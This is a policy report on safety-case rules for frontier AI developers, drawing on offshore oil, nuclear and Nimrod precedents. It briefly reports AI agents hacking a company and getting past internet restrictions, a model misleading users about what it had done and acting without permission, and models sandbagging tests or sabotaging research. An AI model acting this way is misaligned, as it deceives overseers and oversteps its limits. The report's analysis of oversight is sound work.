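# Requiring safety cases from competing AI companies: approval bodies, trade secrets and neutral reviewers

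## What a safety-case rule for AI companies would require

A safety case is a document in which the maker of a hazardous system argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms already write them, as do suppliers of military equipment. A safety-case rule for AI would require them from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer would have to submit a safety case before a dangerous step, such as a large training run or the release of a new model, and could not proceed until an outside body had accepted the case.

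In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) names the incident as a spur to new bills in Congress. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) links the move to the break-in and to early signs of the next model's hacking ability.

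### The four parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard requires a structured argument that is "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* adopts this standard as its starting point. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI and divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrated these four parts with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary chatbot.

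The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the case holds. Here the system is a network with a trillion parameters. Anyone with a free account can use it through the company's servers, while a second AI monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also allows for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the company has to write a new case.

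The objective is the standard that the system must meet. Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No company can measure a risk that small by running the system and counting disasters, so the safety case relies mostly on its argument. In the sketch, this is an "inability" argument that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it stays below a series of red lines, each marking a dangerous capability. The evidence for those claims consists of a report on how the company identified the risks, a record of the experts it consulted about the red lines, test results with the scripts that produced them, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to the model's capabilities.

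A reviewer then has to check whether the smaller claims, if true, add up to the objective, and whether the evidence supports each of them. The case can fail even if the model passes every test in the file, because the red lines can leave out a route to mass harm that nobody thought to test. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their own sketch would overcome that assumption, even for near-term systems.

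### Tests, frameworks and audits

AI companies already produce a good deal of safety paperwork, and it is easy to take some of it for a safety case.

A capability test measures what a model does under test conditions. It can be evidence in a safety case, but it doesn't include an argument about what the result implies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that the company paused access while it built new tests. To make a safety case for that model, OpenAI would have had to state and defend the claim that its tests covered the failures that mattered. A reviewer might also have missed the gap in the tests, but would have had an explicit claim to challenge.

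A safety framework is a company's policy for all its frontier models. It lists the capabilities that the company watches for, the thresholds at which it adds protections, and the protections themselves. A recent example is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices line up with Californian and European law. A safety case concerns one system in one setting. It may use the framework's thresholds, but it has to show both that the company followed its own policy and why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

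The line between a safety case and an audit is less clear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes audits in which independent experts, with deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety claims and compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. The same experts could review a safety case. But in a pure compliance audit, the auditors don't question the standard, so a company can pass and still be dangerous if the standard is incomplete. Safety cases grew out of this complaint. After a series of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said companies were following the old design rules without examining the safety of the whole system.

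Replacing fixed rules with safety cases makes a regulator's leniency harder to spot. Rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to see whether the regulator is applying them, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and the decision to accept it depends on judgement. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are still the better choice for frontier AI, because nobody yet knows which precise rules would keep the risk low and because developers know far more about their systems than any regulator does. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in the industries that use them, and that critics have long accused them of producing false assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, which is some evidence in their favour, though practitioners are hardly neutral.

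### Who has to prove what

Under most laws, a company may carry on an activity until the government shows that it is dangerous. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress follows this pattern. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could block a model only by asking a federal judge to halt it. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

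A safety-case rule reverses this burden of proof by requiring the company to show that a step is safe before taking it. When the facts are clear, the two arrangements lead to much the same decision, since both would stop a plainly dangerous model. When the evidence is too thin to establish either danger or safety, the company can go ahead under Anthropic's draft but must wait under a safety-case rule. Evidence about frontier AI is usually thin, so the choice of who carries the burden will settle many decisions.

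Some proposals shift part of the burden of proof to AI companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described talks about letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, though Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. It did not report any requirement that companies wait for permission. The European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier put it more strongly, telling reporters that companies must prove that citizens can use their services safely. But the measures he mentioned in Dünya's *AB'den yapay zeka şirketlerine net mesaj* (September 2026) were information requests and tests by the EU's cybersecurity agency, neither of which amounts to a permit requirement. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose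 the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. After the November midterms, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found that it was still unclear what form Congress's AI effort would take.

In law, a full safety-case rule is called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes in detail how to apply it to AI, defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, unless a regulator explicitly approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. This is how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft types and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs.

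In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company shipped 633 crates of a liquid strep-throat medicine after its laboratory had checked only the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to turn one down. Lawmakers extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962. Such deadlines matter because, if the regulator's silence counts as consent, an understaffed agency again has to prove danger, and has limited time to do it.

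Safety cases and approval regulation can exist separately. A government could collect safety cases for information without having the power to stop anything, or a court could use one years later to decide whether a developer had been negligent. An approval scheme could also rely on a fixed list of tests without requiring a safety argument. The rule discussed here combines the two, so a company must make a safety case to get permission.

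### From filing to decision

A safety-case rule involves four parties. The developer writes the case. An assessor, an outside specialist or organisation, examines it and reports. The approval body, which may be public or private, must accept the case before the company can proceed. The regulator is the public authority with the legal power to demand a case and to stop the activity. One agency can fill several of these roles.

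*Certified Safe* lays out a scheme in which a company planning a model above the law's size threshold must file with the regulator before training starts. The filing gives the model's details, a timetable, an estimate of how its capabilities will grow, and proof that the agreed security measures are in place. If the regulator authorises the run, the company trains the model under monitoring. During training, the two sides draw up a list of requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment for each. After training, the company runs the experiments and, under a safety-case rule, builds its argument on the results. The assessor looks for gaps in the reasoning, repeats some of the tests and reports to the approval body, which accepts or refuses the case. Acceptance comes with conditions on how the company may deploy the model and what it must keep monitoring afterwards. If the case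 is refused, the company may not deploy the model, and the regulator has the power to enforce this.

Actual proposals leave some of these parties out. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create an under secretary of commerce to license independent assessors, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". As WLRN describes it, the bill provides assessors and a regulator but no approval body, because a company doesn't need permission before it proceeds. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps every role in-house. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to the public, and says an internal advisory group and a board committee can review the decision. This is structured like approval regulation, except that the company approves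 its own models.

### One country, several companies

The rule is a domestic law that binds companies within one country's jurisdiction. It needs no treaty and does not cover developers abroad. It also assumes that there are several competing companies, each with its own models, investors and secrets.

Safety cases can also be used when there is only one developer. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a future in which the US government merges the development of human-level AI into a single project under its own control. The project uses safety cases at formal checkpoints between stages, and a board with authority from Congress decides whether it may train its next model. The board can see everything because there are no domestic rivals to shield from one another, and no domestic competitor gains from the delay when it refuses. An approval body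 for separate companies would read the secrets of all of them, and each refusal would give the other companies more time to compete. But only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so it could feasibly read each case closely.

Any rule has to work even though nobody fully understands the systems under review. The inability argument in the chatbot sketch works only while models are too weak to do great harm. After that, a company has to argue that a dangerous model will not use its abilities, and good behaviour in tests is poor evidence for this if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural evidence cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that full cases for much more advanced models were not yet possible, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026)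 still treats them as an "aspirational north star". The research is also young. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists the main work on safety cases for AI alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend) and notes that none of it has been formally peer reviewed. So a lax rule would let companies file documents that prove nothing, and a strict rule could amount to a temporary ban. Buhl and colleagues accept that a strict rule could have this effect, because they think a sufficiently dangerous system should not be deployed until someone can write an adequate case for it.

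A safety-case rule would also have to protect trade secrets. A useful case describes the model's architecture, training and safeguards, which is roughly the information that a competitor or a foreign intelligence service would most want. Outsiders can do some work without these details. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses an established assurance method to examine a case that Google DeepMind had already published, which argues that a model is unable to scheme (to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes). But a company chooses what to publish, and an approval body would need the parts that the company leaves out. It would also have to keep them from leaking to other companies whose cases it reads.

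A safety-case rule would also need people who can follow the argument, and most of them work for the companies. The later jobs of people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to checking what AI developers claim, give an idea of how small the pool is. One contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to a California state agency.

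## Safety-case rules in offshore oil, nuclear power and defence

Finding people who can read a safety case is an old problem. In April 1991 the British government created a division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) to regulate offshore oil and gas, and told it to prepare for a safety case from every installation in British waters. The division began with about 100 staff, had 226 a year later and hoped for about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise its yearly funding from £13 million to £35 million. Barrell, who ran the division, gives these figures in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992).

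### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them immediately. The main one was that the operator of each installation should be required to submit a safety case to the regulator.

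The fault on Piper Alpha lay in how two jobs interacted, so checking equipment piece by piece would not have caught it. The new safety case therefore had to cover every activity on the installation and how the activities affected one another. The operator writes it, in consultation with the workforce. Barrell left this to the operator because he believed only the company could make its own safety management work, and he expected companies to learn about their risks by doing the analysis.

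The operator has to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks, and reduced them to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". The courts have interpreted this phrase to mean that a company may leave out a precaution if the time, trouble and cost of taking it are far out of proportion to the risk. But the company has to prove that it has done everything reasonable. Cullen also wanted some tough minimum standards, and Barrell rejected the idea that everything should be negotiable case by case.

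The regulator then decides whether to accept the safety case. Some companies disliked this step because the rules for chemical plants on land only required companies to file a report containing certain information. Barrell replied that an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and that it would be inconsistent to require a demonstration and then not judge it. He also pointed out that offshore workers are isolated and can't easily escape a fire. If a submission fell short, HSE would discuss the deficiencies with the company and ask for a revised one.

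The regulator accepts a safety case late in a project, when changes are expensive, so the current rules require the operator of a new installation to send a design notification first, as Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* explains. The operator must also set up a verification scheme, under which an independent competent person checks that the safety-critical parts are suitable. HSE's *Verification* makes this a duty for the life of the installation. The regulator judges the argument in the safety case, and the verifier checks the equipment. Neither can do the other's job very well, and both are needed because equipment such as fire pumps can fail even when the argument has been accepted.

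An accepted case lasts as long as the installation. The operator has to submit a revision for some large changes, such as converting another kind of installation to production. It must also review the whole case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. Between these points the regulator's hold is weaker than the word "acceptance" suggests. It can comment only on material changes and on failures to follow the case, write Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*

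Parliament and the regulator have rewritten the 1992 regulations twice. The 2005 version came after a decade of experience, and the 2015 version put into British law an EU directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico. The number of separate regulations grew from 17 to 41, and the 2015 version added major environmental damage to the accidents that a case must cover. Thompson and Taylor, who are safety consultants, describe cases of 800 to 1,000 pages that go unused once the regulator has accepted them. They blame the requirement that the document be self-contained. Specialists in corrosion, wells, diving, electrical systems and a dozen other subjects each look for their own details in it, and the rules also call for information on lavatories and washbasins. Thompson and Taylor ask whether all this reduces risk or just keeps consultants in well-paid work. They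 want to keep the regime but with a much shorter document about major accidents that links to the rest.

### Hold points in nuclear power

An offshore operator needs its main acceptance before operations begin, while the builder of a British nuclear power station needs permission repeatedly before the station can operate. Nuclear licensing is therefore the closest precedent for a rule that requires an AI company to get permission before its next step.

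The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses the site under 36 standard conditions, which are reproduced in its *Licence condition handbook* (2017). Condition 14 requires the operator to produce safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning. Under condition 19, the operator divides construction into stages and, where ONR requires it, may not start work or move to the next stage without ONR's consent. The operator must also supply documents that justify the safety of the proposed work. Conditions 20, 21, 22 and 35 apply the same mechanism to design changes, commissioning, modifications and experiments on existing plant, and decommissioning. Under condition 31, ONR can order the operator to shut down any process on the site, and the operator may not restart it without consent.

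A hold point is a stage at which work stops until the builder has permission to continue. ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) lists the usual ones. The builder needs permission before it places the first structural concrete for a building that matters to nuclear safety, and supports this request with a pre-construction safety report. It needs permission again for commissioning, which includes bringing nuclear fuel onto the site, and again before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. Each request comes with a safety report suited to that stage, so the safety case expands as the project progresses.

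Hinkley Point C, a twin-reactor station in Somerset, shows how long this can take. Its builder, NNB GenCo, got a site licence in 2012. In October 2016 ONR required the company to get consent before pouring the first concrete for the "technical galleries", the first structure that mattered for nuclear safety. ONR gave consent in March 2017, but it did not cover the rest of construction (ONR, 2017). The next hold point was the concrete base under the first reactor. For that decision ONR's specialists sampled the company's documents and separately assessed whether its organisation was capable of the work. In December 2024 the company had ONR's consent to install the first reactor vessel, a 500-tonne steel container. By then, according to ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024), inspectors had examined the vessel's structural integrity, the readiness of the site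 and the team, and the company's installation procedures.

None of these steps could have released radiation, because there was no fuel in the reactor. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) explains that the regulator controls them anyway because early work can rule out safer options, leaving the company unable to reduce the risk as far as it should have by the time a hazard exists. Once the concrete has set, for example, a safer layout may cost so much that the company can call it unreasonable. A regulator that waits until a plant is dangerous therefore has fewer and worse choices than one that intervenes during design.

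The licence is itself a kind of hold point. ONR's first assessment of Sizewell C, in Suffolk, found two unresolved matters, and ONR withheld the licence until the company had dealt with them. It granted the licence in May 2024 (ONR, 2024). World Nuclear News' *Nuclear site licence issued for UK's Sizewell C* reported that the licence did not allow nuclear construction to begin. The licence gave ONR the power to require the company to seek permission first.

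ONR doesn't use its full legal powers for every request. Breaching a requirement that ONR imposes directly under the licence is a criminal offence. Operators can also write extra hold points into their own procedures and let ONR decide when to release them. These "derived powers" have no statutory basis, but they are more flexible, and ONR can use the licence conditions if a company ignores them. For minor work, ONR may take the safety case for information and let the operator proceed.

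This flexibility gives companies an incentive to make a project look minor. ONR warns its inspectors that a company may put an activity in too low a safety category, or split one project into several proposals that would belong in a higher category if combined. It therefore recommends that inspectors occasionally sample work in the lower categories. Under an AI rule with a size threshold, a developer could similarly describe one long training programme as a series of small updates.

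A safety case must pass the operator's own review before it reaches ONR. Each operator must have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. The committee can only advise, but the operator must tell ONR if it intends to reject the advice, and why. The operator also sends ONR a record of each meeting within 14 days. ONR prefers to receive the case after this internal review. If it accepts an early draft, it gives no formal feedback, because commenting on drafts could compromise its independence. It usually plans on three months for its own review.

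Critics of the nuclear regime complain mainly about delay and expense. In 2025 the prime minister asked John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the Office of Fair Trading, to lead a taskforce on nuclear regulation. World Nuclear News' *Taskforce calls for reforms to UK nuclear regulation* quotes its interim finding that increasingly complex regulation had caused huge delays and ballooning costs, "often for marginal benefit". Fingleton (2025) presented the final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, as a way to speed up delivery without compromising safety. The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. It expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The taskforce criticised nuclear regulation as a whole, so its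 findings do not show how much of the delay comes from hold points. They do show that a country with one of the most developed safety-case regimes in the world can still conclude that some of its safety gains do not justify the expense and delay.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and reached an exposed hot-air duct. The duct was part of the aircraft's design, and the danger had existed for decades.

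BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2004, for a project team at the ministry. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. BAE had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, yet gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete. Neither the project team nor QinetiQ, which the ministry was paying for independent advice, checked it properly. All three assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief.

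On paper, the Nimrod had the parts of a sound regime, with an author who knew the design, a customer with the power to refuse and an outside adviser. All three failed in the same direction, and another reviewer who shared their assumption would probably not have helped. Something similar happened in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that officials and companies practised a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while formally complying with procedure.

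Haddon-Cave wanted shorter, more readable documents, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would think about danger instead of reassurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. In an influential early paper on AI safety cases, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, written by people from the safety-assurance field, objects that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the proposal overlooks this history. The objection is accurate, but it gives reviewers little reason not to read both.

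### Leveson's objection and the practitioners' reply

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that confirmation bias can weaken even a carefully written safety case. This is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to read ambiguous evidence the same way. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she draws on psychological research to argue that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will collect evidence of safety, while engineers asked to show that it is unsafe will look in different places and interpret what they find differently. She thinks safety specialists are useful because they try to show that a system is unsafe, while the engineers who build it already try to make it safe and to convince themselves that they have succeeded.

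This applies more strongly to a company that needs the case to succeed. A developer that has invested billions of dollars in a model would have a financial reason to believe its own argument, as well as the psychological one.

Practitioners reply that Leveson is describing safety cases done badly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* says that in established practice, the people writing a safety case first identify hazards, assess the risks and decide how to control them, while the system is still being designed. The argument then reports that work. Without that work, the document is a rubber stamp, or "paper safety", which practitioners have warned one another about for years. Tim Kelly, a leading researcher on safety cases, complained about "shelf-ware" in 2008, before the Nimrod report came out.

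The reply is partly convincing. Hazard analysis requires people to look for what could go wrong, so a company that does it properly is already doing much of what Leveson asks. But if practitioners classify every failed safety case as one that was made incorrectly, no failure can count against the method. A regulator needs to know how often companies working to deadlines produce bad safety cases, and whether a reviewer can recognise one from the document. The Nimrod reviewers could have done so by counting the open hazards.

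A regulator can also guard against its own bias. For exceptional decisions, such as those likely to attract public scrutiny or a challenge from the company, ONR asks at least two senior people who were not involved in the decision whether they support it. To avoid groupthink, they must answer in writing and may not discuss their views until everyone has answered. An approval body for AI could copy this at very little cost. It could go further and pay one team of assessors to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous. Those assessors' jobs would then depend on pursuing Leveson's opposing goal.

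### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

British waters have had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety-case regulations arrived in 1992, but luck alone could easily explain that record. If such disasters would happen at random once every 25 years on average without safety cases, the chance of having none in the 34 years to 2026 would be e^(−34/25), or about 26%. It would take about 75 years without one to bring that chance below 5%.

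Researchers can get larger numbers by counting leaks of oil and gas, the usual first step towards a fire. But HSE began its systematic register of offshore leaks only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so there is no comparable series from before the reform. Reported leaks have fallen a long way since the 1990s, but North Sea production has also fallen, and the industry has run its own campaigns against leaks.

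The definition of a major accident has also changed. Thompson and Taylor compare the 1992, 2005 and 2015 versions. The first two counted any helicopter collision with the installation. The 2015 regulations dropped that category and include some events with a significant potential to cause death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt. Anyone comparing totals across these years first has to recount the accidents under one definition.

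Even with perfect data, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes made around the same time. Within about two years, Britain moved offshore safety from two government departments to a single regulator, planned to quadruple that regulator's staff, and protected safety representatives from dismissal for raising concerns. Any of these changes could have prevented accidents without safety cases. All existing installations came under the new rule during the same transition period, so no group of British platforms remained under the old one for comparison. A researcher could compare Britain with a country that had no safety-case rule, but the two would also differ in equipment, weather, workforce and inspectors.

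Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on safety cases is scarce and that the nature of the risk makes it difficult to produce. Thompson and Taylor say it is widely accepted that writing a case during design reduces major accidents. However, they found no sign that anyone had carried out a thorough review, before the 2015 expansion, of whether the existing regulations did so. The accepted view may well be right, since companies that have to look for hazards will find some of them. But it rests on professional judgement and this plausible mechanism rather than a measured effect, so there is no basis for quoting a percentage reduction.

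### What carries over to AI

The nuclear practice of controlling work before it becomes dangerous seems to transfer well to AI. A half-trained model may be harmless, just as an empty reactor is, but the developer has already chosen the data, training method and architecture, which may be very expensive to change later. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises most existing work on AI safety cases for focusing on whether a finished model is safe to deploy and paying little attention to decisions made during development. It compares this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, when engineers rely on choices made throughout its design. The Nimrod shows the danger of leaving the safety argument until the end, since its safety case came some 30 years after the aircraft entered service and mostly confirmed what the people involved already believed.

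The British experience also supports funding the regulator before the cases arrive. Barrell's division was hiring while the regulations were still in draft.

Other parts of these rules depend on conditions that AI lacks. A nuclear builder submits one design and spends years constructing it. ONR's three-month review is short by comparison, but it is about six times as long as the training pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026. An AI developer can also change a model after approval in ways that an inspector could not see by walking around the site. The thorough review that offshore rules require every five years would come too late for a product that its maker may replace within months.

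Offshore regulators know roughly what can go wrong. The regulations define major accidents to include fires, explosions, loss of control of a well, structural damage and failures of diving equipment, and a specialist can ask for the calculation that shows a relief valve is large enough. Nobody can write a comparably complete list for a frontier model, or calculate whether a safeguard is strong enough. Kierans and colleagues accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident, but they think recent catalogues of AI risks make the nuclear approach easier to adapt. They also cite Rismani and colleagues, who tried hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning systems. The methods revealed hazards, but needed continuous monitoring after deployment to be workable.

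AI also lacks the decades of operating records that engineers use to estimate how often a pump or valve fails. Frontier developers collect a lot of data on how people use their models, but each new model can behave differently from the last, and data on past use is little help in assessing new abilities. An AI safety case will therefore have to rely more on argument and less on failure rates than a nuclear one. This makes it more vulnerable to Leveson's objection, because an author has more room to interpret thin evidence favourably. Having operating data does not prevent this, however. The people who wrote and checked the Nimrod's safety case treated its more than 30 years of operating data as a reason not to look for hazards.

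## Which steps in development need permission

A British nuclear builder needs consent before pouring the first safety-related concrete and again before bringing fuel to the site. Companies also develop frontier models in stages, and a law could require permission before any of five steps: starting a large training run, continuing reinforcement learning, letting employees use the model, using it to automate AI research, and releasing it to the public. Leading companies already test at some of these points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, found that company policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. A required permission, or hold point, goes further than a test because work stops until someone accepts the result.

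### Five possible hold points

A large training run starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Requiring permission at this point lets an approval body question the plan while changes are still easy to make. It can also check that the company can protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, before they exist. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic recently chose to delay pretraining of its next model from November to January to strengthen the protection of its weights and improve alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety incident prompted the decision. But because the model can't be tested before it exists, an approval body has only a forecast of its abilities at this stage, and the check won't catch a model that turns out far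 more capable than forecast.

Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to complete tasks, often with software tools. Because the model is now taking actions, it can do harm before training ends. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that this happened during a training task. A check before public release comes too late for such failures. Requiring permission each time training continues also gives assessors a partly trained model to examine. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI held back its largest planned run in August, it first did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved. This hold point does not cover what the company or its customers later do with the finished model,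 or abilities that come from better tools and prompts without further training.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work, which may give it access to company code and documents. A model that behaves well in isolation may misuse this wider access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes a statement in which OpenAI accepts that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. Anthropic has already postponed the internal deployment of one leading model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. The documents that companies write to comply with current law tend to apply from a later stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models that the company has deployed externally, and internal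 ones only in some cases.

A hold point before internal deployment does little against misuse by outsiders, who have no access to the model at that stage. It can also deprive reviewers of evidence from internal use. OpenAI found failures in its long-running model through limited internal use, after the model had been through the existing tests. An approval body could avoid this problem by letting a small group of employees use the model first.

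Using a model for AI research should have its own hold point because a model that is harmless when drafting emails may be dangerous when helping to build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, this leads to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. The danger is that AI advances faster than people can check it, or that a model sabotages the research and shapes the next model to serve its own aims.

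On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to improve future ones. Regulators could extend the wait, which he compared to a control rod in a reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has said nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, but that statement sets no point at which to stop. Waiting before using a new model this way would not cover progress that human researchers make themselves or with older models.

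Public release is the easiest step to police, since everyone can see it happen. It is also when outsiders can first misuse the model, and by then the company has gathered most of its evidence. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had sometimes misled users about what it had done and gone ahead with tasks without asking permission. Thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. So the decision kept a flawed product from customers without ending development of the underlying model. A company that cancels a release also still has the weights, which someone could steal.

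OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical", the more dangerous level, needs them during development, even if the company has no plan to release it.

### What triggers a filing

A law can't require a safety case every time somebody trains a small model, so it needs a trigger. The trigger could be company size. Anthropic's policy framework, as Baker Botts describes it, covers developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This would exempt small firms, including any that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

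Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is more closely tied to the model itself. A company can calculate it before training begins, and a regulator can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Besides splitting up a programme, developers can stay under a threshold by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Better methods also make any fixed threshold obsolete. Suppose engineers learn each year to get the same ability from half the compute. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take an eighth as many in three years, and a threshold of 10^25 would no longer cover it.

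A rule can instead require a new check each time compute grows by a set factor. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI preparedness framework*. Another early commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues that a change in risk could plausibly appear within a threefold increase in compute, because in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase. Testing at every doubling would put at least two tests within a fivefold increase. A company that tested less often might see the ability only once it had fully emerged.

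A threshold based on capability would be closer to what the public cares about, if capability can be measured. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards at successive capability thresholds. The first threshold would test monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictors have lower perplexity, and a model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

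OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers a week earlier to agree on shared measures of progress, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. According to InfoCom, he concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve reasoning. A law that relied on perplexity alone could miss progress during reinforcement learning, the stage where OpenAI now wants safety documentation. The published scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

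A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests that matter. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers this likely enough to plan for in its August 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. It expects assessors to catch most of this deception by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks and having AI auditors search the company's work for signs of it. Even honest tests can measure an ability only after the company has created it, so a capability trigger can cover the start of training only if it relies on forecasts.

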